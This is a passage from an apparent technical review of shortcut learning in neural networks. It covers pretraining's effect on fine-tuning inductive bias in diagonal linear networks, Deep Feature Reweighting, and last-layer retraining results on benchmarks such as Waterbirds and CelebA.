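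Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, include the starting model explicitly in their measurement. As the model trains, they take its loss on each new label, subtract the final model's average loss on a test set, and add up the differences. Labels that a pretrained model already predicts well add little to the sum. In one of their toy cases, an ideal learner chooses among a fixed set of rules, and a single example is enough to identify the right rule if every other rule gets that example wrong. They suggest that a few examples can bring out an ability in a pretrained model for the same reason, if pretraining has narrowed the candidates to a small set that includes the right rule.

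An ideal learner that had narrowed its options to "use the bird" and "use the scenery" could choose between them after seeing one waterbird on land. A thousand ducks on lakes would not help, because both rules give the same answer for them. Standard training falls well short of that ideal, since even the 240 images in Waterbirds where the bird and scenery conflict do not settle the choice.

### A network simple enough to solve

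The description-length account takes the cost of each predictor as something to measure. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, instead derive the cost from the pretrained weights, for a model called a *diagonal linear network*. Each coordinate $x_d$ of the input stands for one feature. The first layer multiplies it by a weight $w_d$, the second multiplies the result by $v_d$, and the network adds up the products. There are two copies of these weights, one for positive and one for negative contributions, so the prediction is

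$$f(x)=\sum_d \beta_d x_d,\qquad \beta_d=v_d^+w_d^+-v_d^-w_d^-.$$

The network can compute only linear functions, but it trains differently from an ordinary linear model because each coefficient $\beta_d$ is a product of weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $\beta_d$ changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the squares of its four weights. Early in training on a new task, a feature's coefficient therefore changes quickly if its weights are already large and barely changes if they are tiny.

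The procedure has three steps:

1. Pretrain the network until it fits the first task exactly, which gives coefficients $\hat\beta_d$.
2. Reset every second-layer weight to a constant $\gamma$, and set both copies of each first-layer weight to the sum of their pretrained values. The two copies now cancel, so the network predicts zero for every input but keeps its first-layer weights.
3. Train both layers on the new task until the network fits it exactly.

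When there are fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the new task. Anguita and colleagues prove that training reaches the one with the smallest total cost $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

$$q_k(\beta)=\frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{4\beta^2}{k}}+\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{k}}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{k}}\right),$$

$$\sqrt{k_d}=2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

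The constant $c$ measures the overall size of the weights before pretraining. $\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and compares the starting sizes of the two layers. It is positive when the first layer started larger. Pretraining affects the penalty on a feature only through $k_d$, which grows with the size of the pretrained coefficient. A larger $k_d$ lowers the penalty.

When $c=0.001$, $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0$, a feature that pretraining used with a coefficient of 1 has $\sqrt{k_d}\approx2.002$, and the implicit penalty for giving it a coefficient of 1 in the new task is about 0.23. A feature that pretraining did not use has $\sqrt{k_d}=0.004$, and the penalty for the same coefficient is about 2.95, nearly 13 times as large. The loss contains no explicit penalty, so the difference comes entirely from the weights that pretraining left behind.

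Pretraining also changes how the penalty grows with a feature's coefficient. For a feature that pretraining used heavily, the penalty is close to $\beta_d^2/(4|\hat\beta_d|)$, a squared weight divided by a measure of strength, much like a linear probe's penalty, which divides a squared weight by a variance. A squared penalty favors spreading reliance over many features. With two equally useful features from pretraining, a coefficient of 0.5 on each gives a total penalty of 0.12, about half the penalty for a coefficient of 1 on one of them. For unused features, the penalty is closer to proportional to $|\beta_d|$, and splitting the coefficient reduces it by only about 12%, from 2.95 to 2.61, so the network tends to add few new features.

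### Four regimes of fine-tuning

This penalty depends on the starting weights. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes, calling a regime "rich" if it favors a small set of features and "lazy" if it spreads reliance across more of them.

| Regime | Cost of a coefficient | Where it arises | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Proportional to $\lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | $\lambda$ near $-1$, $\gamma$ near 0 | Needs only new features |
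| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Proportional to $\beta_d^2/\lvert\hat\beta_d\rvert$ | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1 | Needs the same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Proportional to $\beta_d^2$ | $c$ or $\gamma$ very large | None of the three tasks compared |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the first two | Intermediate $\lambda$, small $c$ and $\gamma$ | Needs a few of the pretrained features |

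Pretraining can have almost no effect on which features later training prefers. This happens in the lazy regime that is independent of pretraining, where the new second layer starts with very large weights. $\gamma^2$ is then much larger than the rest of $\sqrt{k_d}$, so the penalty on a feature is almost the same whether or not pretraining used it.

No setting combines the strongest preference for pretrained features with the strongest preference for few features. Two numbers describe this trade-off. The first is the percentage by which the penalty on a feature rises when its new coefficient grows by 1%, and it ranges from 1, which favors few features, to 2, which favors many. The second is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%, and it ranges from 0, where pretraining is irrelevant, to $-1$, where the penalty is inversely proportional to the pretrained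 coefficient. Anguita and colleagues prove that the sum of the two is always between 1 and 2, so the first cannot be 1 when the second is $-1$. Lippl and Lindsey had already found in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) that the sum is exactly 1 when the weights before pretraining are vanishingly small.

Changing the relative scale of the layers moves a network along this trade-off. In this model, $\lambda$ doesn't affect which coefficients pretraining learns, but it determines how each coefficient is divided between the layers. If most of a coefficient is in the second layer, resetting that layer removes most of what pretraining learned about that feature. With $\lambda=-0.99$ and the other settings as before, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is about 2.15 on a feature that pretraining used and 5.26 on an unused one, so the advantage of the old feature shrinks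 from a factor of nearly 13 to about 2.4. The two numbers for the old feature go from 1.89 and $-0.89$ to 1.23 and $-0.23$, which means the network's preference now depends less on what pretraining used and more on using few features.

The best setting depends on the task and on how good the pretraining was. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error for many combinations using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked the results against simulations. When pretraining had recovered its own task perfectly and the new task used all the same features, a more negative $\lambda$ increased the error. When pretraining had too little data to get its coefficients right, a negative $\lambda$ could help even on the same features, because it left the network freer to correct those coefficients.

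### Tests on ResNets and Transformers

Anguita and colleagues then looked for the same effects in deeper networks. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two. To imitate a negative $\lambda$, they made the initial weights of all but the last stage smaller than usual. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the individual settings did not always rank in the same order. Making all the initial weights larger reduced accuracy, and shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was intermediate.

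The networks' representations also changed as the theory predicts for the rich regime that depends on pretraining. After fine-tuning, they varied along fewer directions, most of which came from the pretrained representation. Smaller early layers still helped with a different optimizer, with a split of 60 and 40 classes, and when the new task was to distinguish two digits in photographs of house numbers.

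For the Transformer test, they pretrained a model with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. They then fine-tuned it with nine divisors, some new. Smaller initial weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a vector, generally gave better results. Divisors that shared no prime factors with the pretraining divisors were noticeably harder, as one would expect if fine-tuning reuses features tied to those factors.

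The right adjustment may depend on the architecture. Lippl and Lindsey tried shrinking all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning, which improved ResNets but made Vision Transformers worse. The Vision Transformers already seemed to select a few of their pretrained features without any rescaling.

These experiments support the claim that the size and balance of a network's weights affect how it reuses what it has learned. They give no direct evidence about shortcuts, because the researchers did not control which features the two tasks shared and measured accuracy on ordinary test images, where a network can score well while relying on the wrong feature.

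### Whether the cheap features are the core ones

Description length accounts for a feature's complexity, its accuracy and the amount of downstream data, but it has no formula for how a given course of pretraining changes the model cost. The diagonal network supplies such a formula but treats every feature as a ready-made input. For example, a bird's shape and the color of the water are one coordinate each, and both carry the same penalty if pretraining used neither. Because its coordinates never mix, the network also cannot represent feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes a feature for some inputs and not for others.

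The two theories also differ on whether pretraining must help. In the description-length theory, knowledge the network has absorbed shortens the description of any predictor that uses it. In the diagonal network, the same knowledge can have almost no effect if the second layer is reset at the wrong scale. The theories are compatible if the model's description length covers the whole training procedure, including how the weights are reset, but the colored-digit test did not vary the reset.

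Neither theory shows that the features pretraining makes cheap are the core ones. The formula for the diagonal network makes this easy to see. Suppose the bird and the background always agree in the downstream training set, so that any coefficients with $\beta_{\text{bird}}+\beta_{\text{background}}=1$ fit it. The slope of the cost is $\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2\beta/\sqrt{k})$, and at the cheapest solution the slopes for the two features must be equal. The coefficients are therefore in proportion to $\sqrt{k_d}$:

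$$\frac{\beta_{\text{bird}}}{\beta_{\text{background}}}=\frac{\sqrt{k_{\text{bird}}}}{\sqrt{k_{\text{background}}}}.$$

With the earlier values, if pretraining used either the bird or the background with a coefficient of 1 and ignored the other, the feature it used gets 99.8% of the weight. Changing $\lambda$ to $-0.99$ does not change this split, because it multiplies both values of $\sqrt{k_d}$ by the same factor. Only different pretraining, different downstream data, or a larger $c$ or $\gamma$ would change it.

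Resetting the prediction to zero before fine-tuning is a convenience of this model, and Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study what happens without it. Their network starts fine-tuning with its pretrained coefficients $\beta_d^0$ in place. As the imbalance between the layers vanishes, the main part of the cost becomes

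$$\sum_{d\,\text{unused}}|\beta_d|\;+\sum_{d\,\text{used}}\big(|\beta_d|-\operatorname{sign}(\beta_d^0)\,\beta_d\big),$$

where "used" refers to pretraining. A new feature costs $|\beta_d|$. A feature from pretraining costs nothing at any size as long as it keeps its sign, and $2|\beta_d|$ if the sign reverses. This can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs. Without noise, the requirement grows with the logarithm of the total number of features only for those relevant features that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign.

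Pretraining favors the features a network inherits even when they are irrelevant to the new task. If the labels have no noise, enough data still removes the irrelevant features, because only the true coefficients then fit the data with the lowest penalty. With noisy labels, Declèves and colleagues prove that a network stopped at the right time finds every relevant feature before it adds a new irrelevant one. But it may keep the irrelevant features it inherited, and in general no amount of additional data guarantees their removal. Shortcuts are a harder case, because the proofs assume that features vary independently of one another, and a shortcut is useful to a network precisely because it varies with the core feature.

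## Evidence from retraining only the last layer

Keeping a trained network's representation and replacing only its final layer can separate the features the network contains from the features it relies on. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with networks that used shortcuts. They found that the representations usually contained the core feature in a form that a linear classifier could read, and that most of the failure came from the last layer's weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used the same method in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to work out how much of the core feature comes from pretraining and how much from training on the task.

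### Taking the background away

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
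| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on images where the type of bird always matched the background did very badly on ordinary images. When the background was removed, it recognized birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds.

This is partly because the network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-coordinate example. The background's contribution can therefore outweigh the bird's in a conflicting image, even though the bird's contribution decides the answer when the background is gray.

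For a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights, both the bird and the background are easy to learn, and the background is not simply the easier of the two. When the researchers reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. If the two features always match in training, both tasks give every image the same label, so their results can be combined. Networks trained on such data followed the bird at least 38.4% of the time and the background at least 36.1% of the time in each group where the two features conflict.

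### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

Nobody can erase the background from every photograph a classifier will meet, so Kirichenko and colleagues looked for a last layer that would ignore it. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the final layer. Run held-out images through the remaining layers to get their representations, and scale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
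3. Build a balanced sample by keeping every image from the smallest held-out group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced sample with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps ten times and average the weights.

For two classes, with $z_i$ for the scaled representation of image $i$, the fourth step minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\tau\sum_j |w_j|.$$

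To choose $\tau$, the researchers fit the classifier on half of the validation set and keep the value that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the classifier on the full validation set.

The Waterbirds validation set has only 133 waterbirds on each background, so a sample balanced across the four groups contains 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 representation. An $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which keeps the classifier from fitting accidental details of the sample. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging several fits matters most on CelebA, where a single fit scored about 85% and an average of three scored 88.6%.

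Setting individual weights to zero helps only if individual coordinates mean something. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this on frozen networks by measuring how strongly each coordinate responded to bird pixels and to background pixels. A linear classifier trained on the biased Waterbirds training set reached 60.2% accuracy on the worst group using all of a ResNet-50's coordinates, and 67.7% using only the 100 that responded most to birds. Selecting coordinates worked much less well after a random rotation of the representation, which preserves all the information but spreads it across coordinates. They found no such specialized coordinates in DINOv2, a newer self-supervised network, so an $\ell_1$ penalty may suit some pretrained networks better than others.

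### Results on the four benchmarks

The usual point of comparison is group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss, it minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

and so requires a group label for every training example. DFR requires them only for the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

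| | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A classifier that doesn't use the shortcut has somewhat lower average accuracy, because the averages weight each group by its share of the training set, where the shortcut works. The gains are smaller on the two text datasets, and DFR scores three points below group DRO on MultiNLI.

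Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the smallest groups from the training data and used them only to fit the new last layer. Standard training then reached 31.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 21.7% on the worst group of CelebA. Fitting a new last layer raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%. The networks had therefore learned representations from which the last layer could read the core feature, even though they had never trained on an image where that feature conflicted with the shortcut. They found an exception in synthetic images that pair a digit with a photograph, when the shortcut never fails and the core feature is much harder to learn.

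Training settings also affected the network's original predictions far more than how well the core feature could be decoded from its representation. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. This is a reason for caution about using worst-group accuracy before DFR to measure what a network has learned.

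Retraining the last layer on reused training images instead of held-out ones lowered the CelebA result from 88.3% to 80.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute such drops to the network having already fitted the training images, which makes its representations of rare training examples unlike those of new examples from the same group. Training every layer from scratch on the balanced validation data gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds, since a few hundred balanced images are enough to reweight existing features but far too few to learn them.

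### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to two known habits of ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

The background experiments used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and 45,000 training images. A last layer fitted to the ordinary images correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds. After a new last layer was fitted to images with random backgrounds, swapping the background left the prediction unchanged 92.4% of the time, up from 87.5%. On images that combined an object with a background from another class, the classifier predicted the background's class 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8%, so about three quarters of those errors remained.

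Reliance on texture proved harder to correct. Researchers measure *shape bias* with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and count how often a network classifies them by shape. Retraining used Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces each object's texture with that of an unrelated painting.

| Training images | Shape bias, whole network trained | Shape bias, only last layer retrained |
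|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | n/a |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 34.0% |
| Both | 34.7% | 30.6% |

When trained on stylized images alone, a new last layer achieved about a fifth of the increase in shape bias that full training did, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. With both stylized and ordinary images, full training increased shape bias much less. A new last layer achieved about two thirds of that smaller increase and lost only 1.5 points of ImageNet accuracy. The ImageNet representation evidently contains some information about shape that the original last layer underused, but not enough in a form that a linear classifier can use to match a network that had to learn shape from the beginning.

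### Robust training mostly changes the last layer

If group DRO worked by teaching a network better features, its advantage over standard training should remain when both networks get a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues made this comparison, adding FMOW, a dataset of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, grouped by world region. They stopped group DRO early, when its worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest.

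| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Standard training, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (identities merged) | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

Retraining the last layer with DFR shrinks group DRO's lead over standard training in worst-group accuracy from 46.6 points to 1.7 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a lead of 21.8 points becomes a small deficit, with 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for standard training. The comparison may even favor group DRO, because the researchers tuned only its settings for worst-group accuracy. DFR improved the best group DRO networks only on FMOW, which suggests that group DRO already finds a nearly optimal last layer. The FMOW gains also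 come partly from adapting the last layer to newer images, since the validation and test images are more recent than the training images.

Two other common remedies, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and shorter training, follow the same pattern. Of all the weight decay strengths tried on CelebA, zero gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR but the highest after it. On every dataset, five or fewer passes through the training data were enough for nearly the best DFR result. Longer training rarely made that result worse, even when worst-group accuracy before DFR declined. The last layer may rely more on the shortcut late in training while the core feature stays readable.

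The choice of pretrained network did change the representation. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on FMOW and a set of chest X-rays, varying architecture and pretraining. On all but the X-rays, a network's in-distribution accuracy predicted its worst-group accuracy after DFR roughly linearly, but predicted its worst-group accuracy before DFR less well. Before DFR, many Waterbirds networks scored about 20% on the worst group regardless of their average accuracy. The CelebA network with the best worst-group accuracy without DFR, a ResNet-101 at 51%, had lower average accuracy than the strongest network.

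Vision Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ consistently. Among ResNet-50s, supervised pretraining on ImageNet gave the best representations, and three self-supervised methods came close. The strongest networks usually combined a newer architecture with more pretraining data, so the linear relationship does not separate the effects of the two.

The gain on the X-ray dataset may have been unusually small because the dataset doesn't allow a fully balanced sample. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. The dataset has no known images of healthy patients with drains, so Izmailov and colleagues fitted the new layer to all the validation images instead.

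### What pretraining supplies and what task training adds

The representations in these experiments come from pretraining and from training on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues removed each source in turn for a ResNet-50 and then applied DFR.

| Worst-group accuracy after DFR | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining and task training | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
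| Task training only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Pretraining supplies most of the core feature on Waterbirds, while task training can supply nearly all of it on CelebA. Dataset size helps explain the difference. CelebA has 162,770 training images, 34 times as many as Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are too few to learn a good representation of birds from scratch.

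After standard training, and before the last layer was retrained, the same networks had worst-group accuracies of 6.9% on Waterbirds and 39.8% on CelebA without pretraining. With pretraining, the figures were 74.9% and 46.9%. The gain was much larger on Waterbirds, where the networks could not have learned the core feature from the task data alone. The CelebA data were enough to learn the core feature, and pretraining left the networks' reliance on the shortcut almost unchanged there.

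Izmailov and colleagues extended the comparison to many more networks and found that, for most of them, training on Waterbirds hardly improved the representation. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, reached 94% without task training and 94.3% with it. A version with further training on the standard ImageNet classes reached 97.2% after training on Waterbirds. ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, so ConvNeXt Large had already learned from labels to tell the birds apart. The 94% score is therefore good evidence that pretraining can make a core feature easy to read when the pretraining labels cover that feature, but weak evidence about features those labels don't cover. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds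 as a main test of feature learning.

On the other datasets, training on the task improved every network. The best CelebA result rose from 88.3% with a frozen pretrained network to 92.2% with one trained on the task. Satellite images and chest X-rays look little like ImageNet photographs, so a network has to learn more of the relevant features from the task. Pretraining was still needed on the satellite images, where a ResNet-50 trained from random weights did poorly.

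The clearest case of the two sources depending on each other comes from language. Izmailov and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the MultiNLI label and another to predict the shortcut, which is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. DeBERTa is a later language model in the style of BERT.

| Worst-group accuracy of the new last layer | Label, before task training | Negation word, before task training | Label, after | Negation word, after |
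|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 57.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

The task has three labels, so BERT's representation before task training supports little more than guessing. A BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4%, while pretraining and task training together gave 73.8%. Pretraining therefore helps BERT mostly by improving how well the network learns the task during full fine-tuning, and a linear classifier on the frozen network can badly underestimate that benefit.

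Pretraining also made negation words less readable relative to the labels. A new last layer detected negation words with 94.9% accuracy in the BERT-Base trained from random weights and 83.6% in the pretrained one, even though the pretrained network was much better at the actual task. Of the four pretrained models, DeBERTa-Large had the most readable labels and the least readable negation words. This fits the idea that better pretraining makes the intended feature relatively easier to learn, though four models from two families are a small sample. On CelebA, training on the task likewise made gender less readable in many networks, while on Waterbirds and the satellite images the shortcut's readability did not change consistently.

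The gap between decodable and preferred features also appears in frozen image representations. Darbinyan and colleagues found that linear classifiers could predict both the bird and the background well from frozen pretrained representations. Yet an unpenalized classifier fitted to the biased training set reached the 60.2% mentioned above for the ResNet-50, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of classifier fitted to images evenly split between land and water. They call 82.9% an upper bound, but it applies only to their fitting method, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% from a frozen ResNet-50 with balanced groups and an $\ell_1$ penalty.

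### Later tests and newer networks

Those results date from 2022, and later experiments have reproduced the improvement in worst-group accuracy more reliably than its size. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) refitted the last layers of four frozen networks: a ResNet-50, CLIP, DINOv2, and a Vision Transformer with supervised ImageNet pretraining. For the ResNet-50, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is well below the original 92.9%, but the researchers deliberately kept the network's training simple and measured accuracy on a different pool of images.

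Across all four networks and both datasets, ordinary last layers had worst-group accuracies between 20% and 84%, and the group-robust methods, including DFR, averaged between 63% and 95%. Octadion and colleagues excluded 33 of 200 runs for low worst-group accuracy, so these ranges are somewhat too high. The overlap between the two ranges shows that on some newer representations an ordinary last layer already does fairly well.

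When Holstege and colleagues combined DFR with whitening, they used an $\ell_2$ penalty instead of the $\ell_1$ penalty, and whitening made a significant difference only on Waterbirds. They argue that on CelebA and MultiNLI, balanced data had already moved the classifier away from the high-variance directions. Their Waterbirds validation set was also much less balanced than the usual one. It had only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample could contain at most 52 images, which made the choice of penalty and scaling matter more.

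DFR remains a standard baseline for newer image models. *$A^2$* (2026), which compares its own method with DFR on the same Vision Transformer, points out that DFR retrains the last layer only after the representation has encoded the shortcut. DFR leaves the shortcut in the representation and relies on balanced data to train the last layer to give it little weight. But last-layer retraining can also help when the held-out data are not balanced, and Hill and colleagues investigate why.

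## When last-layer retraining fails and what its gains come from

DFR fits its new last layer to group-balanced data, so we would expect the new layer to rely less on the shortcut. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that retraining can help even without group-balanced data. They split a training set at random, trained a network on one part and refitted its last layer on the other. They balanced the classes but not the groups, so the shortcut was equally reliable in both parts. Worst-group accuracy still rose by up to 17% over a class-balanced network trained on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

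### Where the free lunch came from

Hill and colleagues first suspected that last-layer retraining helps by avoiding the effects of *neural collapse*, in which a network late in training maps all the training examples of a class to nearly the same representation. The common groups would dominate each class's average and bias the last layer toward the shortcut. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a layer fitted to them might approach a maximum-margin classifier that ignores the shortcut.

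The evidence went against both parts of this idea. Hill and colleagues measured collapse by comparing the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance between the averages of the $K$ classes, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring this number to zero. It did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The refitted layer was also still short of the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual steps. And a group's smallest held-out margin said little about its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

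They then varied the *group ratio*, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, from 0.05 to 1 while holding the amount of data fixed and the classes equal. Retraining gave significant gains over standard training only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. With data quantity and group balance controlled, the worst-group accuracies of retraining and standard training had an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA, and about 0.80 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

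When classes were not balanced at either stage, retraining the last layer on equally imbalanced data either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the originally reported gain to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can badly damage full training on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features is not prone to that instability, so it recovers the accuracy the full network would have reached with better balancing. With a few combinations of balancing methods, retraining still beats every standard network by at least one standard deviation, and the choice of held-out examples may matter in those cases.

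### Balancing groups without group labels

Equalizing the classes also changes the mixture of groups, sometimes by a lot. LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of each validation set, so the first two columns below are calculated from the validation counts they list. The other columns show the worst-group accuracies they report.

| | Smallest group's share of held-out data | Share after class balancing | Class-balanced standard training | Class-balanced retraining | DFR |
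|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 81.9% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 61.4% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 67.2% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation set appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and class-balanced retraining is effectively the same as DFR. It also comes close to DFR on CivilComments. On CelebA, blond men remain rare after class balancing, and retraining falls 13 points short of DFR. MultiNLI's classes are already the same size, so class balancing changes nothing, and retraining worsens the results.

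Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, gets closer to balanced groups by using the network's own mistakes. It trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving example $i$ the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}.$$

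Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, and $\gamma\ge0$ sets how strongly mistakes count. At $\gamma=0$, only the class weights remain. At $\gamma=4.4$, an image whose correct class got probability 0.10 counts about 50 times as much as one from the same class that got 0.99. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

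A network that relies on the background does badly on held-out images of ducks in forests, so those images receive more weight without background labels. The examples have to be held out because the network has usually fitted every training image, including those where the background doesn't match the bird. On Waterbirds with $\gamma=4.4$, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight.

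LaBonte and colleagues had a similar idea. They fine-tuned the last layer on held-out examples where the trained network's predictions differed from those of an earlier checkpoint. This brought CelebA to 83.9% and needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data.

### How heavily to weight rare examples

Weighting the loss has no effect on the final classifier when the data are linearly separable. With unlimited data, on the other hand, the right weight for a rare class is simply the ratio of the class sizes. Last-layer retraining often falls between these extremes, with somewhat more examples than coordinates. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for this case, assuming two Gaussian classes and a squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and $\delta$ the number of coordinates divided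 by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per coordinate, the ratio of class sizes is 4 but the best weight is 7. When $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, no finite weight equalizes the errors. With the same 20% class, a representation with 2,048 coordinates would need more than 5,120 examples to stay below that limit.

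The theory also favors weighting examples over discarding some from the common class. DFR balances its groups by discarding examples. In the same example, with each class mean two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give an error of 5.5% for the best weighting and 9.1% for discarding. On CelebA, however, Hill and colleagues found that DFR did consistently better when it discarded examples than when it reweighted or resampled them. They based their weights on ratios of group sizes. According to the theory, such weights are too small when data are scarce, though the theory covers two classes rather than four groups.

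### When the core feature is missing from the representation

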